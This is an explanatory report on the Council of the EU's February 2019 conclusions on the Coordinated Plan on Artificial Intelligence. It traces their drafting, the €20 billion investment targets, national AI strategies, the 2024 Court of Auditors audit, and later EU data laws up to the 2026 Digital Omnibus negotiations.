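# The Council of the EU's February 2019 conclusions on the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence

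## What the conclusions are and how they were agreed

On 18 February 2019, ministers from the 28 countries then in the European Union adopted the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019), a political statement of fifteen numbered paragraphs. The Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence was a programme of joint action that the European Commission had presented on 7 December 2018. The ministers welcomed the plan and called for more investment, national AI strategies, wider access to data, ethics guidelines and a review of existing law. The conclusions created no legal obligations. The EU passed a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, but the fact that the conclusions came first does not show how much they contributed to it.

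The ministers were those responsible for industry and the internal market. At the same meeting they debated how AI would affect the competitiveness of European industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council, 18-19/02/2019* (2019). Agence Europe, in *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence*, reported that the discussion was public and that support for the conclusions was unanimous. Niculae Bădălău, Romania's minister for economy, called the conclusions "guidelines for future EU actions", though they were not binding.

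### The institutions and the legal status of conclusions

The Council of the EU and the European Council are separate bodies. The Council of the EU, or simply the Council, is where ministers of the member states meet, and the subject determines which ministers attend. For the internal market, industry, research and space, they meet as the Competitiveness Council. The Council adopts most EU laws together with the European Parliament. The European Council is the meeting of heads of state or government. It sets the Union's general political direction and passes no laws.

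The European Council and the Council of the EU both issue "conclusions". The European Council adopts its conclusions by consensus at the end of its summits, and they cover a wide range of EU priorities. Conclusions of the Council of the EU are narrower because each set comes from ministers responsible for a particular policy area.

Neither body can normally propose laws. That right belongs almost entirely to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Ministers can amend or block the Commission's proposals, and conclusions let them state their views before there is a proposal.

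Council conclusions are "not defined in the EU Treaties" and therefore do not bind anyone, but "they can have legal effect", according to the Council's guide *Conclusions and resolutions of the Council*, last reviewed in May 2026. Its example is an invitation to the Commission to present a legislative proposal. This is a weaker effect than the phrase suggests, because the Commission may decline, and Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union then obliges it only to give the Council its reasons. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, calls these texts "soft law", meaning that they have political weight but no legal force.

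A government that ignored the 2019 conclusions therefore broke no law. The Council could use them to record a common position, prompt governments and the Commission to act, and coordinate national efforts. Their fifteen paragraphs do not include the strongest request open to the Council, which was to invite the Commission to propose a law on AI.

Press coverage at the time blurred most of these distinctions. New (2019), in *EU Members Adopt Plan To Make Europe A Leader In Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the "European Council of member states" had adopted an "all-encompassing plan". In fact, the Council of the EU had adopted conclusions about the plan, and the passages New quoted as the plan's come from those conclusions. The difference matters when working out who promised what, because the detailed actions, sums and dates are mostly in the plan, which the Council only welcomed.

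### From the October 2017 summit to the Coordinated Plan

The European Council made the first political push on 19 October 2017, when its members pointed to the need for a European approach to AI. At the Digital Day, a Brussels event on 10 April 2018, governments launched a voluntary declaration of cooperation on AI, which all member states and Norway signed. On 25 April the Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which aimed to raise investment and uptake, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. The strategy defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals, a definition broad enough to cover both spam filters and driverless cars.

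The Commission also offered in April to write a coordinated plan with the member states by the end of the year, and on 28 June 2018 the European Council invited it to go ahead. In July, Austria, which held the Council's rotating Presidency in the second half of 2018, circulated the Council of the EU's *Governance of the Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Europe* (2018) as a discussion paper for senior officials. The Commission, Norway, Switzerland and the member states drafted the plan from June to November, with the member states working through the Member States' Group on Digitising European Industry and Artificial Intelligence. In February 2019 the ministers welcomed the plan, which their own governments had helped to write.

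The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a short communication that introduces the plan. The plan itself is in the annex, *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The communication groups the joint actions into four areas, which the annex divides more finely.

- Investment: the headline was a target of €20 billion a year, public and private money together. The Commission also wanted a new research partnership with industry and a network of large test sites open to users from across Europe.
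- Data: the Commission planned common European data spaces in fields such as manufacturing and energy, where organisations could pool data for training AI. With the member states it would also support a database of anonymised health images from patients who volunteered them, at first for the most common cancers.
- Talent: the Commission counted more than 600,000 vacancies for digital experts, and 240,000 Europeans in Silicon Valley in 2017. It promised support for master's and doctoral students in AI, while member states were to compare ways of keeping skilled people.
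- Trust: an independent group of experts was already drafting ethics guidelines, and the Commission undertook to report by mid-2019 on gaps in the law on safety and liability.

The plan was a first edition, mainly for 2019 and 2020. The member states, Norway and Switzerland had agreed to review it every year and expected it to run into the next decade, possibly until 2027.

The Commission ended its communication by inviting the European Council to endorse the plan, but did not ask the Council to do so. The European Council met a week later, on 13 and 14 December. In February, the ministers cited that summit only for the more general point that the single market should embrace the digital transformation, including AI. The next Presidency initiated the ministers' own conclusions.

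### Six weeks of drafting

Romania took over the Presidency on 1 January 2019 and became responsible for drafting the conclusions. Its first version of the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the Coordinated Plan* (2019) is dated 4 January and has thirteen paragraphs. The text went to the Working Party on Competitiveness and Growth (Industry), a committee of national officials, which met four times that month. Between meetings, Romania reissued the draft under the same title on 10, 17 and 28 January, each time marking its additions and deletions.

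| Document | Date (2019) | Paragraphs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15672/18 | 4 January | 13 | Working party, 7 January |
| 5100/19 | 10 January | 14 | Working party, 14 January |
| 5278/19 | 17 January | 15 | Working party, 18 January |
| 5721/19 | 28 January | 15 | Working party, 30 January |
| 6177/19 | 11 February | 15 | Ministers, 18 February |
| 6331/19 | 18 February | 15 | Adopted text |

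The Presidency's first draft attributed the October 2017 summit to the Council, which is easily confused with the European Council. The second draft, of 10 January, named the European Council instead and added the April 2018 declaration.

The Council of the EU's *List of working papers* (2019) includes 43 sets of written comments on the draft from 22 of the 28 member states between 8 and 24 January, not counting two revised versions. The list gives only the country and subject of each paper, and the marked-up drafts do not attribute their changes, so the public record does not show which government proposed any given amendment. The closest thing to an explanation is in the covering note to the text that went to ministers, the Council of the EU's *Conclusions on the coordinated plan on artificial intelligence* (2019), which states that the Presidency made its changes to "strike the right balance"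 between the interests and objectives of member states.

A further version, document 5808/19 of 4 February, went from the working party to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors or their deputies that settles texts before ministers adopt them. Coreper confirmed the wording on 6 February. The fifteen paragraphs it sent to the ministers (6177/19) are identical to those they adopted (6331/19).

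The ministers' debate on 18 February thus did not affect the wording, and Romania had not intended it to. A second group of officials, the High Level Working Group on Competitiveness and Growth, had prepared the debate on 24 January using the Council of the EU's *Coordinated Plan on AI* (2019), a Presidency note that already gave the adoption of conclusions as the expected outcome. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation of the Competitiveness Council on 18-19 February 2019* (2019), Romania asked the ministers what difficulties they faced with their national AI strategies and what measures beyond the plan would help industry and small firms. Both questions were about what governments would do next rather than about the conclusions.

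### How to read the verbs

Every statement in the conclusions has its main verb in capital letters. No treaty article ranks these verbs, but by convention they follow a recognisable scale.

"Takes note of" is one of the weakest phrases in the conclusions. The ministers use it to acknowledge a fact or a document without approving it, as with the shortage of engineers and AI specialists (paragraph 8). They use "encourages" when they favour an action but leave the decision to whoever would carry it out, as when they encourage public administrations to help develop AI services (paragraph 10). "Calls for" is a demand, such as the one for "stronger development, deployment and uptake" of AI in all economic sectors (paragraph 1). "Welcomes" and "supports" are mostly for things that others have already done or promised. The ministers use verbs such as "underlines" and "stresses" to declare a matter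 important without asking anyone in particular to act on it.

The January drafts suggest that negotiators cared about these gradations. In the first draft, ministers supported the Commission's readiness to help public bodies buy AI systems, but from the second onwards they only appreciated it. The wording on small firms became stronger. The Presidency first highlighted the importance of their involvement, then changed this to "encourages" on 10 January and to "strongly encourages" by 17 January.

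A strong verb can still introduce a modest request, though. The call in paragraph 1 is not addressed to anyone, so no one in particular is responsible for acting on it. In paragraph 9 the ministers call on member states and the Commission, but only to exchange best practices.

### Industry, jobs, skills and public services

Several paragraphs of the Council of the EU's text contained little to dispute. Paragraph 1 originally only welcomed the plan. On 17 January the Presidency added the call for wider uptake and the aim of making Europe "a global leader" in AI.

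Paragraph 3 concerns space. The ministers welcomed the Commission's intention to link its AI strategy with the EU space programme, and singled out data from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, as a resource for new commercial services and for monitoring climate change. The first draft mentioned climate before commerce, but the adopted text reversed the order. Paragraph 4 concerns small firms. The ministers wanted every enterprise, "small or large, high-tech or not", to be able to use AI, and wanted smaller ones to get help through testing and experimentation, for instance in test-beds for particular applications.

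On jobs (paragraph 7), the ministers acknowledged that AI would disrupt the labour market and looked forward to a report from a separate expert group, due in spring 2019, but they proposed no measure of their own. The wording became firmer on 17 January, when "possible" was dropped from the first draft's "possible disruptive impact". The adopted version also includes a more positive phrase, AI's "potential for transformation", which was added after 28 January.

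The paragraphs on skills and talent are more detailed. In paragraph 8 the ministers asked for digital skills, with a special focus on AI, at all levels of education; the first draft had mentioned primary and secondary schools. They also wanted more vocational training and lifelong learning, better gender balance in the field, and specific action at EU level to keep researchers in Europe. Paragraph 9 adds support for master's and doctoral students and for AI modules in joint degrees with subjects such as law or psychology. Much of this restates the plan. The most pointed request is for action to keep researchers, but the ministers did not specify what the action should be or who would pay for it.

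Paragraph 10 is about public administrations as developers and buyers of AI. The ministers encouraged them to offer AI-based services and welcomed the Commission's intention to explore using AI to monitor and enforce single market rules. They also mentioned an assistance hub for public buyers as one way the Commission might help.

Paragraph 13 expresses general support for the plan's cooperative side, including the exchange of best practices, synergies and closer cooperation across the Union. Two changes were made after the draft of 28 January. In that draft, ministers supported member states' efforts to put "European companies" among the world's drivers of AI, while the adopted text refers to the EU itself. The adopted text also adds a clause encouraging all stakeholders to help develop technical standards for AI, with competitiveness as the stated reason.

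## The calls for investment and national strategies

The fifteen paragraphs of the conclusions contain no spending figures. In paragraph 2 the ministers underlined the "crucial importance" of increasing investment in AI, and in paragraph 14 they strongly encouraged "all economic actors" to increase it, without saying by how much. The Coordinated Plan includes figures, which the ministers had available. Romania repeated the plan's target of €20 billion a year in the Council of the EU's background paper for the ministers' debate, dated 5 February. The next day Coreper confirmed a text of the conclusions that omitted the target.

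### What the two €20 billion targets count

In the plan, the European Commission set investment targets of €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020 and €20 billion a year for the following decade. Both targets combine public and private investment across the EU.

The Commission contributed €1.5 billion to the three-year total from Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme, 70% more than in 2014–2017. It estimated that the total would exceed €20 billion if member states and companies made "similar efforts", but the member states had agreed only that national efforts needed to increase.

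The annual target of €20 billion would mean €7 billion from the public sector and €13 billion from companies. The Commission proposed that EU programmes supply at least €1 billion of this a year from 2021 to 2027. Private investment had been far below €13 billion. The Commission cited a McKinsey estimate that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

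The plan is unclear about when the annual target must be met. The Commission wrote of €20 billion "per year over the next decade", but also of investment "gradually reaching" that level. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, takes the target to be €20 billion in each year of the decade, or €200 billion in all. Later Commission publications treat it as a level to reach by 2030, which is much easier to achieve and cannot be missed before then.

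### An earlier deadline and looser commitments

The Council of the EU's first draft gave governments until the end of 2019 to adopt national AI strategies, six months longer than the plan did. On 17 January, the Presidency moved the date to mid-2019 to match the plan, but its other changes to the same sentence made it less demanding. That day, it also replaced the "investment levels" that each strategy was to outline with "envisaged investments". The new wording meant that a government could list investments it only hoped to make, instead of figures that someone could check later.

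On 28 January, "welcomes the intention of Member States" became "encourages Member States". The original wording implied that every government meant to adopt a strategy, so a government with no such plans could accept the new wording more easily. All the versions also allowed a state to add "Artificial Intelligence dimensions" to another strategy or programme instead of adopting a separate AI strategy.

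In paragraph 5, the ministers supported spreading AI capacity to every member state through centres of excellence, an online platform for AI tools, and digital innovation hubs, which help local firms adopt digital technology. Funding was to come from EU programmes proposed under the next Multiannual Financial Framework, the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027, which governments were still negotiating.

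The first draft also mentioned the cohesion funds, which go mainly to the EU's poorer regions. By 17 January, references to these funds and to individual programmes had been removed. In the Council's draft of 28 January, the Presidency again named programmes (Digital Europe, InvestEU, Horizon Europe and the Single Market Programme) and also mentioned the European Investment Bank. It did not restore the reference to the cohesion funds, although the Commission had suggested in the plan that they could help pay for the hubs. The published drafts contain no explanation for the omission.

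The reservation about the budget talks came last, after 28 January. The ministers' support was now "without prejudice to the ongoing negotiations on the next MFF". A government could therefore back the AI programmes in the conclusions and still argue for cutting them in the negotiations. At the same stage, the Presidency added a sentence stressing the programmes' importance for AI, but it did not commit anyone to funding them.

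A smaller change to paragraph 2 also concerned money. The first draft called for "new research and innovation partnerships" between industry and academia, but from 17 January the text mentioned only stronger "collaboration". The Commission had proposed a new partnership of this kind in the plan and expected companies to commit "specific and high investments" to it. The ministers supported closer collaboration in general but did not endorse the partnership.

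### Who was to monitor the plan

In paragraph 15, the ministers stressed that the Council "should play a key role" in monitoring the plan and updating it every year. The first draft gave this role to the Competitiveness Council, together with the group of national officials that had helped write the plan. It also noted that other Council formations (groupings of ministers) were responsible for the ethical and security aspects of AI. The draft of 17 January gave the monitoring role to "the Council", drawing on the officials' work, and referred to "certain aspects" instead of "ethical and security aspects". The adopted text left out the point about other formations.

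The conclusions still mention the Competitiveness Council, but for a different job, the "task" of bringing industrial competitiveness into all EU policies, including AI. Until 28 January the drafts called this a "horizontal role". The most likely explanation for these changes is that other ministers did not want industry ministers to take charge of AI. Naming the whole Council avoided that quarrel but left no particular set of ministers responsible for the monitoring.

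The Commission and the member states have revised the plan once, in 2021, rather than every year as intended. They revised it to accelerate investment, carry out the national strategies, and align policies so that the EU market would be less fragmented. They also added priority sectors, including health, agriculture, mobility and law enforcement, but left the investment target unchanged.

### National strategies

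When the Commission presented the plan in December 2018, five member states had a national AI strategy with a dedicated budget: Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Commission listed twelve more that were developing one, so 17 of the 28 member states had a strategy or were working on one before the ministers encouraged them to do so.

Agence Europe reported on the day of adoption that some countries, such as Ireland, seemed set to miss the mid-2019 deadline. Ireland published its strategy in July 2021, two years after the deadline. But it had arguably complied with paragraph 14 before the ministers met, because the Commission had listed it among the countries whose broader digital strategies already included action on AI. Because paragraph 14 allowed such a loose alternative to a dedicated AI strategy, it is hard to say which countries missed the deadline.

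By spring 2024 the number of national strategies had risen to 23, according to the European Commission, which conceded that some had come "with delay". The latest full count is in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025 and funded by the Commission. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic research and policy, surveyed all 27 remaining member states in 2024 and interviewed officials from 23 of them. As of December 2024, 24 had adopted a strategy and the other three were preparing one.

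However, only 12 of the 27 had a dedicated budget for their strategy. The rest paid for AI through individual ministries or general digital programmes, so their AI spending is difficult to isolate. If paragraph 14 was meant to get governments to say what they would invest, this count is the more relevant measure of its success.

The Commission credits the plan with the spread of national strategies. The OECD's interviews partly support this, since most governments had considered the plan when writing their strategies. But officials wanted more practical guidance on how to meet the plan's goals, and the OECD concluded that domestic agendas largely determined the strategies' content. This evidence does not isolate the effect of the ministers' own encouragement, which repeated a deadline the Commission had already set.

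### Measured investment

The best annual figures come from Commission staff. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, estimated AI investment in the 27 current member states from 2018 to 2020. They took official statistics on economy-wide spending in four categories: research and development, skills, data and equipment, and intangible assets such as design and brands. They multiplied each amount by the share they attributed to AI, based on patents and scientific publications. For the lower estimate they averaged these shares from 2000 onward, and for the higher one only from 2010, which gave AI more weight.

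| Year | Estimated AI investment (€ billion) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7.4–8.2 | |
| 2019 | 10.6–12.5 | 43–51% |
| 2020 | 12.7–16.0 | 20–28% |

The amounts for 2018 and 2019 follow from the percentages and increases that Evas and colleagues published. The three years total roughly €31–37 billion, well above the plan's €20 billion, even though this total excludes the United Kingdom, which was still a member when the Commission set the target.

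That result depends heavily on what counts as investment in AI. Skills, which include the pay of computing specialists and university teachers, made up 34% of the 2020 total. The estimates also changed considerably between editions. *AI Watch* (2021), from the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, put investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion. A year later, the figure for 2019 was more than a third higher. Research made up 10% of the 2019 total in the earlier edition and 30% of the 2020 total in the later one, so a change in how the analysts counted research probably explains much of the difference.

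Even by the higher estimates, EU investment in AI was below €20 billion in 2020. The public sector accounted for about a third of the total, or €4–5 billion, against the €7 billion the Commission wanted. Both editions projected that total annual investment would pass €20 billion by 2025 if growth continued at a similar pace.

A fixed sum was also a poor measure of success for ministers who wanted Europe to be "a global leader", because the EU could do well against its own target and still fall behind. Evas and colleagues estimated that in 2020 the United States spent nearly twice as much as the EU in the categories they could compare, which excluded skills. According to the Court of Auditors, the EU's overall gap with the United States more than doubled from 2018 to 2020, to over €10 billion.

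### The 2024 audit

In May 2024 the Court of Auditors published its Special Report 08/2024 on the EU's AI ambitions. It had announced the audit in *Artificial intelligence in the EU* (2023), which put the EU support foreseen under the two versions of the plan at nearly €10 billion. According to Pingen (2024), in *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*, the auditors assessed how the Commission coordinated the plans and related legal reforms from 2018 to 2023, how it carried out measures to help AI innovations spread after the 2018 plan, and how it managed AI research funding from 2014 to 2022. The Brussels Times' *EU is lagging behind US and China in investments in artificial intelligence* reports that they examined a sample of Horizon 2020 projects to assess the research funding. Because the audit was of the Commission, it did not examine the Council's own promise to monitor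 the plan.

The auditors judged the plans comprehensive and broadly in line with international practice, but found the targets vague and out of date. Nobody had established how much each member state would contribute to the EU total, so there was no overview of whether the EU was on course. The Commission also lacked a proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed. Its coordination with member states had only "limited effects" because it had neither the governance tools nor the information it needed. Four countries still had no AI strategy almost five years after the deadline.

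Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the Commission came close to its €1.5 billion target for 2018–2020, but fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for 2021–2022 because Horizon Europe, the next research programme, started late. No EU body coordinated the projects, and the EU paid for three separate efforts to classify AI technologies that had no contact with each other. Horizon 2020's AI projects led to an average of 0.65 patent applications per €10 million spent, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole. Private co-financing did not increase significantly, a serious weakness in a plan that relied on companies for about two-thirds of the money.

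The Commission disputed part of this, replying that EU funding for AI in 2021–2022 was more than €3 billion, well over the target that the auditors said it had missed. Its figure counted money mobilised in calls for proposals, and its tagging covered the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe, so the auditors may have used a narrower measure. The two institutions' figures differed by more than €1.5 billion over two years of spending, which lends some support to the auditors' complaint about monitoring.

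The Commission accepted four of the eight recommendations and rejected four. Most of the rejected ones would have tied spending to particular countries or required closer tracking. The Commission argued that national investment targets might lead governments to all put money into popular areas such as generative AI and neglect others. This objection is weak, because a target for how much a country invests does not dictate what it invests in, and governments can duplicate each other's projects without a target. The Commission had a stronger case against closer tracking. It argued that the rules for the 2021–2027 budget provided for tracking only climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and that a new category would mean more paperwork for everyone who received funds.

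### The Council's response

Ministers responded to the audit on 5 November 2024 in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). They agreed that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark", invited the Commission to define new ones with the member states, and called for a revision of the 2021 plan. They sided with the Commission on most of the disputed recommendations.

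| Auditors' recommendation | Commission | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the EU investment targets | Accepted | Agreed |
| Agree national investment targets | Rejected | Warned that they could distort investment |
| Monitor the plan regularly | Accepted | Welcomed the new monitoring framework |
| Consider a special financing scheme for small AI firms | Rejected | Doubted its value and suggested private investment instead |
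| Give small firms a single access point to AI facilities | Accepted | Supported it, through the innovation hubs |
| Tag AI spending across the EU budget | Rejected | Did not want a greater monitoring burden |
| Set AI-specific performance targets | Rejected | Wanted measurable targets, and a review of whether AI-specific indicators were needed |
| Do more to get research results used | Accepted | Supported it |

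The Council took its phrase about the benchmark, and most of its argument against national targets, from the Commission's replies. Ministers also had their own reasons to agree. In 2019 they had preferred "envisaged investments" to "investment levels", and five years later they again avoided figures that would bind individual governments. They also repeated their reservation about the budget, saying that the next MFF could give priority to AI, but "without pre-empting the negotiations".

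The earlier texts that the ministers recalled in 2024 include both versions of the plan but not the 2019 conclusions. The economic and finance ministers, not the Competitiveness Council, approved the response at one of their meetings.

### Newer programmes and an old target

The Commission started new programmes before the plan's next revision. In January 2024 it presented a package worth about €4 billion up to 2027, mostly for generative AI. The largest item was €2.1 billion for "AI factories", which give firms and researchers access to supercomputers suited to AI. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for much larger computing sites. The Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI in industry and public services, followed in October 2025. Ministers had welcomed the intention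 to adopt it in the same paragraph that called for a revision of the plan.

These programmes pursue several of the plan's aims but have not replaced it. The European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, a notice about the OECD's findings, still described the plan as "revised in 2021" and its aim as investment of at least €20 billion a year by 2030. The Commission had accepted the auditors' recommendation to reassess that target by mid-2025.

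## The call for wider access to data

In paragraph 6 of the conclusions, the ministers turned from money to data. Most modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. A program that detects tumours in scans learns from thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, and it will do badly if it is trained on too few scans or on scans from only one kind of patient. In the annex to the Coordinated Plan, the European Commission attributed the expansion of AI to large data sets, combined with faster computers and better connections.

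Much of the data that European developers could have used was in separate collections, in different formats and under different conditions. For example, one hospital may never see enough cases of a rare disease to train a program, so the Commission promised to support registries of such cases. It considered public-sector data a particular asset because its quality was often very high, and wanted to make it easier for small firms to use.

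### What paragraph 6 asks for

The Council of the EU first called for more "secure and high quality" data from both public and private holders. For public data, the Commission wanted governments to identify data sets suitable for training AI. It also planned to spend €10 million on collecting material in languages that are less common online, to improve translation software. It relied on persuasion for private data, through a new support centre that would offer companies model contracts and advice on sharing.

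The ministers also wanted "trusted common European data spaces". The plan's cancer-image database is a small example of what one might contain. Hospitals in several countries would contribute scans, and developers could train diagnostic tools on all of them. The Commission also intended to link national collections of genomes, after 19 member states had promised to make at least a million genomes accessible by 2022. It expected the two projects to lead to a larger health data space. In January 2023 it launched the European Cancer Imaging Initiative to connect collections of images across the EU.

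Pooled scans are of little use if a program cannot read many of them. An interoperability framework prevents this with shared formats and technical rules. In a Council of the EU note of 10 January 2019, Romania gave the example of a self-driving car, which needs smart traffic systems around it as well as its own intelligence. The note added that making such systems work together would require cooperation even between competitors.

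The "governance of data sharing and re-use practices" covers who may use the data and for what purpose. With the cancer images, someone has to decide whether a company may use them to develop a commercial product and what happens when a patient changes their mind.

The ministers gave "virtual warehouses of data and libraries of algorithms" as examples of "trusted data exchange mechanisms", but defined neither term. A virtual warehouse would presumably let users access data from many owners in one place, while each owner kept its own files. A manufacturer could then let a software firm use its machine records to develop a fault detector without handing the records to a rival.

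The last request was for "real-size reference sites" for testing AI. The Commission had in mind places with the staff and equipment to test nearly finished technology in real or almost real conditions, such as a smart hospital, an experimental farm or a stretch of road for automated driving. It wanted only a few, so that countries would not build competing sites. Some could include regulatory sandboxes, where authorities relax certain requirements during a test if the law gives them enough discretion.

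The Commission envisaged about €1.5 billion of EU money for testing sites after 2020, which member states would match. Four sites, for health care, farming, manufacturing and smart cities, started in 2023 with a combined investment of about €220 million. The two sums are not quite comparable because the €1.5 billion also covered sites for testing chips and other components, but the network is clearly much smaller than the plan suggested.

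### How the call for EU rules disappeared

The Council of the EU's first draft, dated 4 January, covered all of this in one sentence. Ministers were to stress the need for more data, "a common European data space" and testing sites, "in compliance with the existing EU legal framework".

The Council of the EU draft of 10 January was much more ambitious. The Presidency replaced the single data space with several "trusted" ones and added the exchange mechanisms. It also inserted a call for "the review and/or development of EU rules" on subjects such as interoperability and data sharing, and deleted "existing" before "EU legal framework", which made sense if the framework was about to change. Romania's note of the same day similarly proposed a comprehensive analysis of EU data rules, covering access, ownership and privacy, to find gaps that the EU could fill over the next five years.

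The Council of the EU draft of 28 January no longer contains the call for rules. The call was almost certainly already absent from the 17 January draft, because the later draft marks every change from the earlier one and shows no such deletion. The 17 January draft instead says that the data spaces should include "an interoperability framework and a governance of data sharing and re-use practices". This wording covers the same subjects, but a framework can be a voluntary standard and governance can be a contract between companies, so neither commits anyone to legislation.

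In the draft of 10 January, the ministers called for EU rules and only welcomed "secure solutions for giving access to data". A week later, the Presidency had cut the words between "calls for" and "secure solutions", so the ministers now called for these technical solutions instead of EU rules.

The published drafts give no reason. The Presidency may have wanted to keep legal questions together, since on 17 January it also created a separate paragraph on reviewing legislation (paragraph 12), but that paragraph does not mention interoperability or data sharing. Alternatively, some governments may have been unwilling to ask for rules whose content they could not foresee. The ministers asked for data to be shared but did not ask for laws that might require it.

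The words "with the requisite safeguards put in place" were added after the draft of 28 January and appear in the Council text that Coreper confirmed on 6 February. In the first draft, the reference to the EU legal framework could apply to the whole sentence, including the data. When the Presidency split the sentence on 10 January, the reference stayed with the testing sites, leaving the request for more data without a legal condition. The new phrase supplied one, although the ministers did not specify which safeguards they meant, and paragraph 6 does not mention privacy or personal data.

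### The laws that followed

The EU adopted four major laws on data access and reuse between 2019 and 2025. The last three built on a data strategy that the Commission published in February 2020.

| Measure | What it makes available, and to whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|
| Open Data Directive (2019) | Public-sector data, for anyone to reuse; selected "high-value" data sets are generally free | July 2021; high-value sets from June 2024 |
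| European strategy for data (2020) | No data directly; it announced nine data spaces and new laws | February 2020 |
| Data Governance Act (2022) | Conditions under which researchers and companies may reuse confidential or personal data held by public bodies, where those bodies allow it | September 2023 |
| Data Act (2023) | Data from connected products such as cars and farm machines, for their users and for firms the users choose | September 2025 |
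| European Health Data Space (2025) | Patients' records, for doctors in other member states; health data, for researchers and companies with a permit | In force March 2025; most access from March 2029 |

Each law corresponds to part of paragraph 6. The directive deals with publicly held data. The Data Act deals mainly with privately held data and also sets interoperability requirements for data spaces. The Data Governance Act regulates the intermediaries that arrange sharing, and the health law creates a data space of the kind the ministers wanted.

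Later EU laws match the conclusions' call for wider access to data, but the match is not evidence that the conclusions influenced them. The Commission had proposed the Open Data Directive in April 2018, and negotiators reached a deal on it on 22 January 2019, almost four weeks before ministers adopted the conclusions. The idea of a common data space also came from the Commission, in a communication of April 2018. If anything, the later laws are closer to the 10 January draft of the conclusions, which called for EU rules on data sharing, than to the adopted text, which omitted that call.

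The data spaces have taken longer. By January 2024 the Commission was supporting them in 14 fields, from agriculture to tourism, but they were at very different stages, and extending them across the EU was still the main challenge in late 2025. The interoperability framework was also incomplete. The Commission did not ask Europe's standards organisations to write standards for a trusted data framework under the Data Act until July 2025. Health has the most advanced legislation, yet a developer who wants to train a diagnostic tool on patients' records through the new system will usually have to wait until 2029, ten years after the conclusions, or until 2031 for genomic data.

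### The proposal to simplify the rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite much of this legislation in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving for businesses at €5 billion by 2029. The package would also amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would repeal the Open Data Directive and the Data Governance Act. Another Council text describes the aim as reducing five data laws to two, the GDPR and the Data Act.

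Repeal would not necessarily reduce access, because the remaining rules would move into the Data Act. During the negotiations, the Presidency rejected many amendments on the ground that they would "reopen substantive elements" of the data laws, according to a Council of the EU note. But it could not easily avoid the Data Act provision that lets a manufacturer refuse access to product data in exceptional cases, if disclosing its trade secrets would probably cause serious economic damage. Governments disagreed enough about this provision that the Presidency asked Coreper for guidance, according to another Council note.

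Berjon (2026), in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, doubts that the package would simplify much. He finds a few provisions that would simplify and more that would work against the Commission's own aims.

### AI training and personal data

The sharpest dispute is over personal data. In 2019 the ministers could ask for "requisite safeguards" without specifying them, but a regulation has to define what they are.

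The Commission first proposed to narrow the definition of personal data. For example, a hospital might replace the names on its scans with codes, keep the key and send the scans to a software firm. Under the proposal, the scans might no longer count as personal data in the firm's hands if the firm had no realistic means of identifying the patients, even if the hospital could identify them. The GDPR would not apply to the firm's use of those scans. That would make pooling medical images much easier, but patients' protection would depend on whether each recipient could identify them.

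In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities objected to the new definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) quotes one of the opinion's backers, the European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Finland asked the Presidency to take account of the opinion, which is dated 11 February in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a compilation of governments' comments. Member states had opposed the new definition since February. In the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, they kept the old definition and instead added rules on pseudonymisation, the practice of replacing names with codes.

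They were more accommodating about AI training. The position includes a new GDPR article under which developers could process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Developers often rely on this basis already, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out, but its use for training has been legally contested, and the article would in principle settle the dispute. The Council would also allow AI training on sensitive data, such as health data, subject to new safeguards.

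In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) considers the legal basis shaky but notes that people would keep the right to object. That right is weaker than consent, because people have to know that a company is using their data before they can object. Before the vote, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that campaigners had attacked the plan as a "blanket permission". The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result "digital expropriation" and wrote that member states had "passed" a change to the GDPR. The second claim is wrong, because the Council had only agreed on its position for negotiations with the European Parliament.

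Supporters answer that clearer rules will lower costs and help European companies compete. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister of state for European affairs, made that case for the Presidency. The argument is stronger for the pseudonymisation rules than for the clause on legitimate interest. The rules could give a hospital and a software firm a common standard to follow. Under the clause, a developer would still have to weigh its interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses, and courts could disagree with the result.

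Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German objections that Rudl describes concern cookie rules and the lack of a prior impact assessment, so the votes are not clear evidence of opposition to AI training. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree, the existing GDPR and the data laws adopted since 2019 remain in force.

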